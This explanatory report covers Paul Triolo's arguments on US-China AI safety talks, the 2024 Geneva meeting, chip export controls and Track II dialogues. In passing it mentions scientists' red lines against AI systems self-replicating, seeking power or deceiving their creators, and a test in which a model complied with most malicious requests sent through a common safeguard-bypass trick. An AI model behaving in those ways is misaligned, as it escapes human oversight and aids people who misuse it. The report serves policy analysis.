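# Paul Triolo on US-China dialogue and cooperation on AI safety

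## Triolo's background and the first official AI talks, 2023 to 2024

Paul Triolo is a technology policy analyst who has spent most of his career studying China's rise as a technology power. He argues that the United States and China, which build the most capable AI systems, need to talk about the dangers of those systems, and that American restrictions on technology sales to China make such talks harder. The talks concern AI safety, which means preventing serious harm from advanced AI, whether because someone misuses it (for example, to attack computer networks or design a biological weapon) or because people lose control of it. The two governments held one official meeting on AI safety, in Geneva in May 2024, then no more for two years, until their leaders agreed in May 2026 to resume talks.

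Track I dialogues are official talks between governments. Track II dialogues bring together scholars, former officials and industry experts, who can speak more freely because they cannot make commitments on anyone's behalf. While officials met in Geneva, a group of American and Chinese experts with close government ties met in Thailand, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024). Triolo works on the unofficial side, and the 21st Century China Center's profile of him mentions Track II dialogues with China on semiconductors, export controls, AI and data governance.

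### Engineer, government analyst, consultant

Triolo trained as an electrical engineer and worked for a semiconductor testing firm in Silicon Valley. He then spent more than 25 years in the US government, where he analysed China's technological rise and advised senior policymakers, according to DGA Group's *Paul Triolo*. According to ChinaFile, he also provided analytic support to the president. In an interview for CSIS's *Paul Triolo*, he said his engineering background made him useful in government because policymakers wanted to hear from someone who knew how the industry worked.

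By 2017 he had moved to Eurasia Group, a political-risk consultancy, where he founded its technology and geopolitics practice. That July the Chinese government released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. Triolo, Rogier Creemers, Graham Webster and Elsa Kania translated the plan into English as *Full Translation* (2017). The four also published an analysis, *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, in which Triolo and Webster wrote about China's prospects of leadership and the policy environment around the plan.

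He is now a partner at DGA Group, a consultancy in Washington, and an honorary senior fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis. The Wire China's *Paul Triolo* says the firm advises companies "across the technology stack", including semiconductor firms, and Open to Debate's *Paul Triolo* lists him as client lead for several large and medium-sized AI companies. Firms that sell chips can lose Chinese customers when Washington tightens its export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools. Some companies in his line of business would therefore welcome his criticism of those controls. That doesn't make him wrong, and his work gives him a view of the industry that few academics have, but it is a reason to check his claims about trade controls against those of people with no clients in the trade.

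### What China proposed in October 2023

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, in his speech opening the third Belt and Road Forum, a gathering of countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the text, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), two days later. It contains eleven non-binding proposals, which do not name any country or set any technical threshold.

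On safety, China proposes a system for testing and assessing AI by level of risk, with management that is stricter for some tiers than others. It says developers should make their systems easier to explain and predict, and ensure that "AI always remains under human control". People should be able to review, monitor and trace what the systems do. It also calls on governments to work together against misuse by terrorists and organised criminals, and on all countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent about AI in the military.

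China says every country should have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size, strength or social system. It calls for countries to share knowledge about AI and release the technology on open-source terms. It also wants developing countries to receive help and have a larger say in setting the rules, and it supports discussions within the United Nations about an international institution to govern AI.

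The passage on technology barriers follows directly from the one on equal rights. China opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to stop other countries from developing AI, and disrupting the global supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". In a separate clause, China asks anyone who provides AI products abroad to respect the receiving country's sovereignty and laws, and condemns using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other states' affairs.

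In *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, Sihao Huang (2023) read the passage on barriers as an attack on US chip controls, a reading that is hard to dispute. Huang also noted that much of the safety language resembled British and American proposals for model evaluations and risk management. The official English text uses "security" where earlier Chinese statements used "safety", but the Mandarin word, *anquan*, covers both. Huang thought the shared concern with risk left room for real cooperation on particular problems. Beijing chose the United Nations as the venue because developing countries carry more weight there than in the G7 or the OECD, the groups of mostly rich countries where much of the Western work on AI rules was going on.

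The Initiative doesn't rank its eleven proposals, so a Chinese official could follow it equally well by discussing how to test dangerous models or by protesting about chips. It also leaves unresolved a tension between releasing models openly and keeping them "always" under human control, which is much harder once anyone can modify them.

### Bletchley, and what Triolo wrote at the time

Two weeks after Xi's speech, on 1 and 2 November 2023, the British government held the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. China attended and signed the Bletchley Declaration, along with 27 other countries and the European Union. The signatories resolved to support an international network of research on the safety of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) and to maintain an inclusive global dialogue. The declaration creates no legal duties.

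China's representative, Vice Minister of Science and Technology Wu Zhaohui, cited the new Initiative at the opening session, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. Wu also joined the closed meetings of government leaders on the second day, which nobody acknowledged publicly at the time. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) described this as notable in itself.

China took part in the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024 but did not sign the main declaration. In October 2024, Triolo and Joshua Meltzer wrote *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. They said the reason for China's refusal was "not entirely clear" and suggested that Chinese officials might be reluctant to join arrangements they saw as Western-centric. They also noted that a Chinese company, Zhipu, had signed voluntary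 safety commitments in Seoul, and guessed that the government had allowed this as a trial balloon.

Meltzer and Triolo do not discuss the Global AI Governance Initiative or the Geneva meeting, which had taken place almost five months earlier. Comments by Triolo on either from 2023 or 2024 are hard to find. His known views on official US-China talks date from 2026, so they reflect two years of hindsight and are not forecasts.

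### The Geneva meeting

At a summit in Woodside, near San Francisco, on 15 November 2023, President Joe Biden and Xi agreed that government experts from the two countries should meet to discuss the risks of advanced AI. When Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Foreign Minister Wang Yi met in Beijing in April 2024, they settled plans for these official talks, as Martina and Hunnicutt (2024) reported in *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*. The talks took place on 14 May.

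American officials lowered expectations in the days before the Geneva meeting. Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss ‘AI Risk’* (2024) reports that they sought only an exchange of views on technical risks, with no joint statement and no "deliverables". They ruled out any technical collaboration or joint frontier research, and said that US "technology protection policies are not up for negotiation", which meant that export controls would not be negotiated. *UPDATE 1-US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*, a Reuters report carried by CNBC Africa, adds that one official complained that China's rapid use of AI in civilian, military and security work often undermined the security of the United States and its allies, and said the talks would be a chance to raise this directly.

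The Chinese announcement described a wider agenda. Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) listed technological risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern", a phrase that left room for the subject the Americans had excluded.

Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center led the US side. Chhabra was senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council (the president's foreign policy staff), and Center was the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. Their delegation included people from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. Yang's delegation included officials from the Ministry of Science and Technology, the Ministry of Industry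 and Information Technology, the National Development and Reform Commission (the economic planning agency), the Cyberspace Administration (the internet regulator) and the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office.

Each government published its own summary the next day. In the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), Watson called the discussion "candid and constructive" and said the United States had raised concerns over the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". Keaten and Chan (2024) pointed out in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* that she did not explain what misuse she meant. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's summary, which the newsletter Geopolitechs translated in full, repeated much of the Initiative, including that AI should be people-centred and that the United Nations should take the leading role.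 The ministry added that China had taken "a stern stance" on US restrictions. The two sides had very little in common beyond recognising that AI brings risks as well as opportunities and wanting to carry out what their presidents had agreed in California.

Manoj Harjani, a Singapore-based researcher, argued in RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), published a week later, that the meeting set a useful precedent and that the next one should address human control of nuclear weapons. Harjani also warned that a second Trump administration might suspend the talks.

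### The Lima statement

The two governments did not hold another round of the AI talks, but they did make progress on the nuclear question. The United States had committed in 2022 to keeping humans in charge of its nuclear weapons, and in early May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China to do the same. On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

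Analysts disagree about how much that amounts to. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025), a report from a US national laboratory, calls it an agreement and the most significant advance in the bilateral talks. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes it as two parallel declarations. On MacCarthy and Schonander's reading, neither country made its restraint depend on the other's, and the diplomats negotiated only when and where to announce it. The wording supports their reading, since Biden and Xi affirmed a principle but did not set up inspections, define human control or arrange further talks.

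The Lima agreement is also not good evidence that the Geneva meeting worked. The United States had made its request before Geneva, and neither government mentioned nuclear weapons in its summary of that meeting. In the same month as the Lima agreement, the United States also gathered the government AI safety institutes of friendly countries in San Francisco and did not invite China.

### Why Geneva led nowhere

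Most of those who have looked back on Geneva think the right experts were missing. They disagree about which side failed to send them.

The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) comes from the center where Triolo is a fellow. It draws on his writing but refers to him in the third person, so it is at best close to his view. According to the roadmap, the Geneva channel did not survive the change of US administration in January 2025, primarily because both governments had relied on diplomats and White House staff, who were generalists and had no institution behind them with authority over frontier models and the ability to test them. On this account, neither government has since fixed this problem.

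Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, gives a different account in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026). He writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, likewise describe American technical experts facing Chinese political officials, so that the talks drifted into politics and trade. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* (2026) cites people familiar with the discussions who said some Americans had privately complained about a delegation heavy with diplomats. This offers some corroboration, but only from the American side.

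The official summaries don't fit the Carnegie and Brookings version very well. A diplomat led the Chinese team, but four of the six bodies on it were the science ministry, the industry ministry, the planning agency and the internet regulator, which together run most of China's AI policy. On the American side, Chhabra and Center held policy posts, and the three institutions present were the White House, State and Commerce. Commerce housed the US AI Safety Institute, the government's main pool of people who could test frontier models, but it also administered the export controls. Neither summary makes clear which part of the department went to Geneva, and neither names anyone below the leaders. Singer may well know who was in the room, but that can't be confirmed from the public record. MacCarthy and Schonander also write that the meeting focused on military uses of AI, but neither summary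 mentions military AI or lists a defense ministry.

Singer's account of the agenda is more convincing, though. The two governments described the meeting differently both before and after it took place. The Chinese did protest about restrictions, as one would expect from the Initiative. But the Americans also raised a political grievance, about Chinese misuse of AI, so it is hard to argue that only one side strayed from the technical questions.

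The roadmap's explanation also has a weakness. Biden's officials stayed in office for eight months after Geneva and held no second round, so the change of administration cannot be what first stopped the talks. A shortage of experts might explain those months. A simpler possibility is that neither side had much reason to meet again soon, because the Americans had asked for a meeting without results, on terms that excluded what the Chinese most wanted to discuss.

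In May 2025 China held a similar dialogue on AI with Britain, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the same four domestic agencies that had gone to Geneva. China's chair was the head of the ministry's arms control department, whereas in Geneva it had been the head of the department that handles relations with the United States. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that the four agencies were China's normal team for talks on AI, and that the ministry had treated the Geneva meeting as part of US-China relations.

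## Triolo's argument that technology controls undermine safety cooperation, 2025 to 2026

Triolo began making his case against the technology controls in January 2025, eight months after the two governments last held AI talks. That month MIT Technology Review published *There can be no winners in a US-China AI arms race*, which he wrote with Alvin Wang Graylin, an entrepreneur who had run a Taiwanese electronics firm's operations in China. Both were also interviewed for WIRED's *Why ‘Beating China’ in AI Brings Its Own Risks*, the week the Biden administration announced new worldwide restrictions on AI technology. They objected to the idea, then popular with the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, that the United States had to "beat China" at AI.

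Triolo expanded the argument on his own in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay from mid-2025. He brought it up to date in June 2026 in The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* and a month later in a podcast interview, Differentiated Understanding's *Paul Triolo on Chinese labs makings chips, SMIC, Huawei*. Put together, these texts give an argument in five steps:

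1. American officials justify the controls by a race for decisive advantage. Triolo traces the first sweeping chip controls, of October 2022, to two ideas that had caught on in Washington: that governments can govern AI by restricting the hardware it needs, and that advanced chips are a "choke point" the United States can close. With these went the belief that the first country to build AI with human-level general abilities would gain a lead that nobody could reverse.
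2. Beijing reads the controls as containment, along with any safety language attached to them. American lab leaders warn that AI could be catastrophic and also say that the United States must stay ahead of China. Triolo thinks that their talk of safety then "can become indistinguishable" from a strategy of denying China technology.
3. Trust falls, and each government draws its AI companies closer. Washington wants the best models inside its classified networks. Beijing steers its companies through procurement, standards and the allocation of computing power. Each government takes what the other is doing as proof of militarisation.
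4. Technical exchange becomes politically costly. Triolo's example is Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. He writes that any proposal to share even a defensive version of it with China would be "politically radioactive".
5. Dangerous capabilities reach malicious groups while the two governments have no common safeguards. "If we accept this race idea, then we're never going to get collaboration," Triolo said in July 2026.

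In the 2025 essay he also thought the race could end in war. Neither government will be sure how close the other is to human-level AI, and if one believes the other is ahead, even wrongly, it might attack the other's data centres as a precaution. Beijing might in that case also move against Taiwan, where the most advanced AI chips come from.

### How well the steps hold up

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* partly supports Triolo's account of the controls' origins. It describes Biden officials who came to believe that human-level AI was close and that chips were the way to stop China from getting there first. But it dates their alarm to the months after ChatGPT's release, and the October 2022 controls came out several weeks before that release. The race idea therefore explains the later tightening better than it explains the original decision.

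Triolo acknowledges that the government's stated reason for the controls was military. He thinks this reason rests on a misunderstanding, because the Chinese companies that build the best models are civilian and have few links to the armed forces. Anthropic disagrees, and says the Chinese military already buys commercial AI systems and uses DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of drones. Both could be right, because DeepSeek's models are open-weight (anyone can download and run them) and an army can use them without the company's help. If so, the labs' civilian character is a weak reason to drop the controls.

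Beijing describes the controls as containment. When Washington tightened them again in November 2026, the Chinese government called national security a pretext, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). It is hard to know how far such statements reflect what Chinese officials believe and how far they are a bargaining position, since a government that wanted the controls lifted would make them whether or not it believed them.

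The fifth step fits worst with Triolo's other views. In The Cairo Review in 2025, he recommended that the whole industry move to open models and called this the "ultimate goal" of regulation. He wanted the transparency, reasoning that governments that can inspect each other's models are less likely to panic about them. But open release is also the easiest way for a criminal group to obtain a capable model and remove its safeguards. By July 2026 he was warning about "uncontrolled access" to advanced models, and said he wasn't surprised that Beijing was considering restricting its own companies' releases. The kind of safety agreement he wants would probably have to limit the openness he had recommended a year earlier.

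### His doubts about a sudden lead

Triolo expects gradual progress. He does not expect any country to win the race in the sense its supporters mean, by suddenly acquiring the power to dictate to everyone else. "We're not gonna wake up one morning and have that capability," he told Differentiated Understanding.

The main challenge to this view is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems with decreasing human involvement. If that process speeds up sharply, a lead of a few months could become impossible to close. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, treats this question as central to the dispute over controls. Anthropic and many China hawks expect such a turning point, while Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang and others see it as another stage of ordinary development. Rhodium's analysts judge that AI cannot yet build its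 successors without people, but may be getting close.

In The Cairo Review in June 2026, Triolo wrote that the world might be less than a year from a self-improvement "moment", though he thought it would not be a clear-cut event like the first nuclear test. A shorter timeline makes his call for talks more urgent, but it also strengthens the case for the United States keeping whatever lead it has. His answer to that case depends on self-improvement being slow enough for two governments that distrust each other to negotiate while it happens, and nobody can yet say whether it will be.

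He has also had to revise his view of who is ahead. In January 2025 he and Graylin wrote that the capability gap between the leading American and Chinese models had essentially disappeared. That is not true now. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, estimated that the best American models were at least several months ahead, while noting that such estimates are uncertain. Triolo himself claimed less in July 2026. He ranked DeepSeek and Zhipu among the world's top four labs, but said Chinese models were "good enough" for most uses and that some customers would still want the most advanced ones.

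A few months' lead can matter a great deal in cyberattacks, because whoever first has a model like Mythos can find the holes in everyone else's software before anyone has repaired them. "Good enough" is therefore a less sensible standard for cyberattacks than for a company choosing a chatbot.

### The cost of decoupling

When the podcast's host asked Triolo for a view that went against the consensus, he said that technology controls and choke points are a "really bad idea" because the two economies depend on each other far more than people in Washington realise. He accepts that the United States could decouple, or deliberately separate its technology industry and supply chains from China's, but he objects that nobody has fully counted what this would cost. In the 2025 essay he put the damage from the chip controls at hundreds of billions of dollars, spread across firms such as Nvidia, ASML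 and Samsung, but did not show how he arrived at the figure.

Rare earths are his best example. China dominates the production of samarium-cobalt magnets, and Triolo thinks an alternative would take ten years to build. He argues that American chips are not a comparable choke point, because Chinese firms have found ways around the restrictions. If he is right, the United States started a contest in which China has more leverage. But rare earths also show that choke points can work, so his claim has to be that Washington picked a poor one.

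He made the case against the controls at greater length in a paper for the Asia Society. According to the summary in *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence*, he argued that the controls began as tight protection for a few critical technologies and gradually spread to large parts of the chip industry. The Asia Society also published a rebuttal, *America's Technology Siege Is Working*, which names Triolo among a "growing chorus of industry-aligned analysts and consultants" and says he has advocated lifting all controls on memory chips.

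Critics also reject his claim that the controls push China into making its own chips. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* argues that Beijing decided on self-sufficiency long ago and will pursue it whatever Washington does, because it knows Washington could cut off supplies at any time. On this view, strict controls add little to China's determination but slow its AI companies. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, would produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

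Rhodium's projections help to show what is at stake. They compare the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms, including what those firms rent abroad:

| Policy | US advantage in 2030 if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | US advantage in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement of controls | 17 times | 5 times |
| A more transactional approach | 5 times | 3 times |

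Strict controls make an enormous difference if Chinese chipmakers struggle, as Anthropic expects, but achieve much less if the chipmakers do as well as Triolo expects. In that second case, his complaint about the controls' cost carries more weight. Neither outcome would show whether the controls affect safety talks, however. The decoupling argument is mostly economic, and someone could accept all of it and still think the controls have no effect on whether the two governments discuss dangerous models.

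### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic published its paper on 14 May 2026, the week of Donald Trump's summit with Xi in Beijing. The company called for tighter controls on chips and for action against "distillation attacks", in which a lab trains its model on the outputs of a rival's. It said these measures might give the United States and its allies a lead of 12 to 24 months.

The argument is partly about democracy and military power and partly about safety. If Chinese labs are close behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A comfortable lead would relieve that pressure. Anthropic also says it supports safety discussions with Chinese experts, and that the prospects for these "are best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage".

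As evidence, the company notes that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. It also cites a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests that used a common trick to get round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These figures are a good reason to worry about Chinese models, but they don't show that a close race causes the carelessness, or that Chinese labs would test more if they fell further behind. American companies would also still be racing each other if they had a lead over China.

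Triolo answered in a Substack post, which the news site Domino Theory quoted that month. He said Anthropic had not explained how deeper engagement on safety could survive the diplomatic effects of "sharper competitive denial". He objected to the accusations as well as the controls, and wrote that a strategy of publicly attributing Chinese progress to theft, loopholes and authoritarian ambition "will make technical safety dialogue harder, not easier".

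He developed the criticism in his June essay. He agrees with Anthropic that advanced AI could enable catastrophic misuse and that governments need to secure it. But he argues that the company conflates this with a separate claim, that the United States and its labs should keep a decisive advantage over China. In his view, the more convincing the first claim becomes, the more reason Beijing has to treat American labs as part of a national security project. Triolo had already pointed out in 2025 that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had shared this concern in 2017, when he warned that a US-China race could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

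Some of the Chinese reaction matched Triolo's prediction. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called Anthropic's paper "inexplicably ill-timed" and complained that the company should have recommended dialogue. But within a week of the paper's release, the Chinese government confirmed that it would hold official AI talks with the United States. This is only a small test of Triolo's argument, because one company's paper is not government policy, but the paper evidently did not deter Beijing from talks.

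ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* also criticizes Anthropic's timetable. It asks why the decisive date had moved to 2028, when Amodei had described a similar pair of scenarios in January 2025 with a date of 2026 or 2027. If the window for securing a lead keeps moving, it is a weaker reason to delay negotiation.

Both sides have commercial interests. Triolo's firm advises chip companies, and Anthropic competes with Chinese labs that give their models away. Their main disagreement is over how to get China to slow down if AI becomes too dangerous to develop at full speed. Triolo and Anthropic's supporters agree that the United States can't slow down alone. According to Rhodium Group, the supporters want controls to hold China back while American labs pace themselves. Triolo wants China to agree to guardrails of its own. Controls don't require Beijing's consent, but they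 can't make a Chinese lab test its models or keep it from releasing a dangerous one.

### Controls as a bargaining tool

By the May summit, American experts were openly debating how the prospect of talks should affect the controls. Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls in the Biden administration, told Politico that talks should be paired with tighter controls, which would "expand the U.S. lead in AI as much as possible". In his view, the United States could then write the AI rules it thinks best and press China to adopt them. He suspects that Beijing sees American interest in talks as a chance to win concessions that would help it catch up.

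Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the new dialogue, also thinks the US lead makes serious talks possible. He told CNBC that the discussions would not be the same if the Chinese "were this far ahead of us", but did not say how much the controls contributed to that lead.

Sebastian Mallaby, McGuire's colleague at the Council on Foreign Relations, calls the controls "an act of aggression" and says Washington should consider loosening them in exchange for a pact on AI safety. In 2025, Triolo had suggested a smaller step, easing controls on chips for running finished models as a confidence-building measure. He has never called for unrestricted trade, and in his 2026 essay he accepts that the United States can protect its lead and "restrict specific transfers".

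A bargain like Mallaby's works only if China wants what the United States can offer. Washington approved limited exports of Nvidia's H200 chip in January 2026, but Beijing did not immediately let its companies buy it. Mark MacCarthy, a Brookings author who wrote about the Geneva talks, thinks China no longer wants its AI industry to depend on American chips, because Washington could exploit the dependence. In *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, MacCarthy (2026) uses this as a reason to relax the controls, but it also reduces what China would concede to have them lifted. Chinese labs and officials may disagree about how much China needs the chips. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese technology company who called the effect of American chip supplies "huge, really huge".

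MacCarthy would relax the controls on their merits and continue safety talks whether or not they are relaxed. In Brookings' podcast *From Geneva*, Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman similarly argue for sustained dialogue despite wider strategic competition. Keeping the two subjects apart lets the governments discuss a dangerous model without first settling an argument about trade. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, cites former officials who say the talks would also give the United States valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

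### Whether the controls stop the talks

Triolo stated a strong form of the causal claim in The Cairo Review in 2025, writing that American policy had blocked progress towards an international system of AI safety and would continue to preclude it. If this means that the two governments cannot talk while the controls stand, it is wrong. They met in Geneva 19 months after the first chip controls, and their presidents agreed on new talks in May 2026 with most of the controls still in force.

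The autumn of 2026 was a harder test. In September, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng agreed to set up a formal dialogue, with a line for reporting AI safety incidents. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) reported that China proposed its own curbs on technology exports, including AI, in October, while the dialogue was making progress. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department issued its new rule. Data centres anywhere in the world now need a licence to rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies, and exporters need one to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil.

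Two days later Trump arrived in Shenzhen to meet Xi. The Chinese account of the talks included a pledge of more cooperation on AI, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). Bessent sat beside Trump at the meeting, although Rhodium Group says the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the new rule. Beijing kept talking to the Treasury even though it was tightening the controls while running the AI dialogue.

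A weaker version of Triolo's claim is still defensible, namely that the controls affect what the talks are about and how much they achieve. At Geneva the Americans ruled out any discussion of export controls, and the Chinese protested about them anyway. Spending time on chips leaves officials less time for testing models. But McGuire could cite the same protest as proof that Beijing uses safety talks to seek trade concessions, and the public record of Geneva doesn't settle which reading is correct.

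One way to separate them would be to see whether China offers more on safety when the controls loosen and less when they tighten. There is little evidence so far. Washington loosened the controls slightly in January 2026 and an agreement to talk followed in May, but Triolo says the main cause was Mythos. That explanation partly supports his opponents, since Mythos was an American model and a sign of the American lead, though it could equally have alarmed both governments. China still promised more cooperation after the controls tightened in November. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, suggests that Beijing blames the latest curbs on divisions within the administration and so has a reason to stay close to Trump personally. If so, its patience may not last. China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures, and the two governments have until 10 January 2027 to extend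 their trade truce.

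## Unofficial dialogue while official talks were suspended, 2024 to 2026

American and Chinese experts kept meeting after the Geneva talks lapsed, and Triolo took part. He joined the American delegation to a Track II dialogue on the digital economy in October 2024 and October 2025. He also travelled to Shanghai for the annual World AI Conference (WAIC) in July 2025 and July 2026.

### How the meetings work

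The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit, and the China-U.S. Green Fund convene the dialogue that Triolo attends. Dennis Blair, a former US director of national intelligence, led the American side in both years. In 2025 the other Americans included an insurance executive, a private-equity adviser, a technology lobbyist and a Stanford scholar. None of them worked for a company that builds frontier models. The Chinese delegation included professors, semiconductor executives and trade association officers.

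The delegates speak off the record. Afterwards the organisers publish their names and a list of joint recommendations, but not who argued for what. Readers therefore can't tell Triolo's own opinions from the compromises in the text.

R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in a different dialogue, explained on a Brookings podcast how ideas from such meetings reach governments. Officials have no time for "100-hour dialogues," so they rely on outsiders to work out the options. A government can then adopt or ignore an idea with "total deniability." That deniability makes Track II's influence hard to trace, because a government that adopts an idea has no reason to name its source.

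The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2026) contains the recommendations from the October 2025 round. The delegates urged their governments to start talks on AI safety and thought compatible testing methods were a more realistic early goal than uniform standards. They proposed that leading labs and safety experts hold a separate dialogue on loss of control, and that the two countries promise not to launch cyberattacks on each other's AI data centres. They also wanted more technical experts on government delegations.

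The same document calls for easier licensing of civilian chips and rare earths. Because the dialogue covers the whole digital economy, safety and trade controls ended up in one text even though no officials took part. The delegates seem to have seen the problem, since they suggested moving AI into a separate dialogue.

They also wrote that Track II was often "the only functioning venue for substantive exchange". People who take part in such meetings are likely to think so, but there was no official AI channel at the time. Speaking for himself, Triolo puts more weight on governments. In July 2026 he told Differentiated Understanding that the coming official dialogue was "the last chance" for the two countries to deal with uncontrolled access to advanced models.

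### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

Edelman's dialogue, on AI and national security, is older. Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run it since October 2019, and the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026) lists 14 rounds.

In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) say these meetings helped lay the groundwork for the Geneva meeting. Ryan Hass, who has taken part in the dialogue for seven years, called the Geneva meeting "shambolic" and diplomatically unprepared, which suggests that any groundwork was poor.

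A clearer result is a collection of essays from early 2026, Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, on what terrorists and criminals could do with advanced models. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, made three proposals:

- The two countries should agree on common limits to what models will help with in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons. Otherwise a criminal can simply switch to whichever country's models have the weakest safeguards.
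- They should share information about people who have tried to misuse models, including examples of the prompts they used.
- They should set up emergency lines, because a group could attack one country and make the attack appear to come from the other.

Qi Haotian, a Chinese delegate, agreed with the aims but wanted small, separate steps that would not hold back AI development in poorer countries. Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings thought Chan's measures made sense but doubted they would be enough. Computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive sites that make traditional arms control easier to check.

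Lu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) covered the same subject for Chinese readers in a March report from Tsinghua, *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响*. Its listed chapters include the replies to Chan by Qi and another Chinese delegate, but not Chan's essay.

Two months later Trump and Xi agreed to official talks. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Bessent said the aim was to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". This is very close to the theme of the essays, but Mythos had appeared in the meantime and made the danger obvious, so officials could easily have reached the same idea without reading them. The incident-reporting line that the two governments agreed on in September resembles Chan's third proposal, although hotlines between rivals have been familiar since the Cold War.

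### Red lines and the scientists

Computer scientists have their own forum, the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua professor who won the Turing Award (computing's highest prize), started it in October 2023 with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. The forum has met five times, most recently in London in 2026, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). It is not strictly a US-China dialogue, since Bengio, for one, works in Canada.

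In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists agreed on red lines, things no AI system should be able to do. These include copying or improving itself without human involvement, seeking power, and deceiving its creators. On the second day they presented the list to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

The scientists met in Venice that September to work on enforcing red lines, which achieve little unless someone can tell when a lab is about to cross one. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* describes a scheme in which developers would have to demonstrate to their own government that a system would stay within the limits, and countries could close their markets to developers that didn't comply. American and Chinese companies would not have to open their models to a rival government, but each government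 would have to trust the other's checks.

Zhang said that many governments, including China's, had used the group's statements when drafting policy, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). However, Zhang helped found the group and did not name a specific policy.

Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise, connects Chinese and foreign researchers between these meetings. Its English-language newsletter, AI Safety in China, lets people who don't read Chinese follow the country's safety research and regulation. Its chief executive, Brian Tse, called for an international consensus on red lines at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Two months later, Concordia AI held a safety forum for Chinese and foreign experts at WAIC (Concordia AI, 2024), and it held another there in 2025. These events put researchers in touch, but it would be difficult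 to show that they changed what any lab did.

### CnAISDA

In October 2024, participants in Triolo's dialogue advised China to consider setting up an AI safety institute and the United States to support its entry into the international network of such institutes. Both recommendations are in the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' earlier *Consensus Agreement* (2025). The United States did not take the advice and left China out when the network met in San Francisco the next month. But in February 2025, during the AI summit in Paris, a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) and described it as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.

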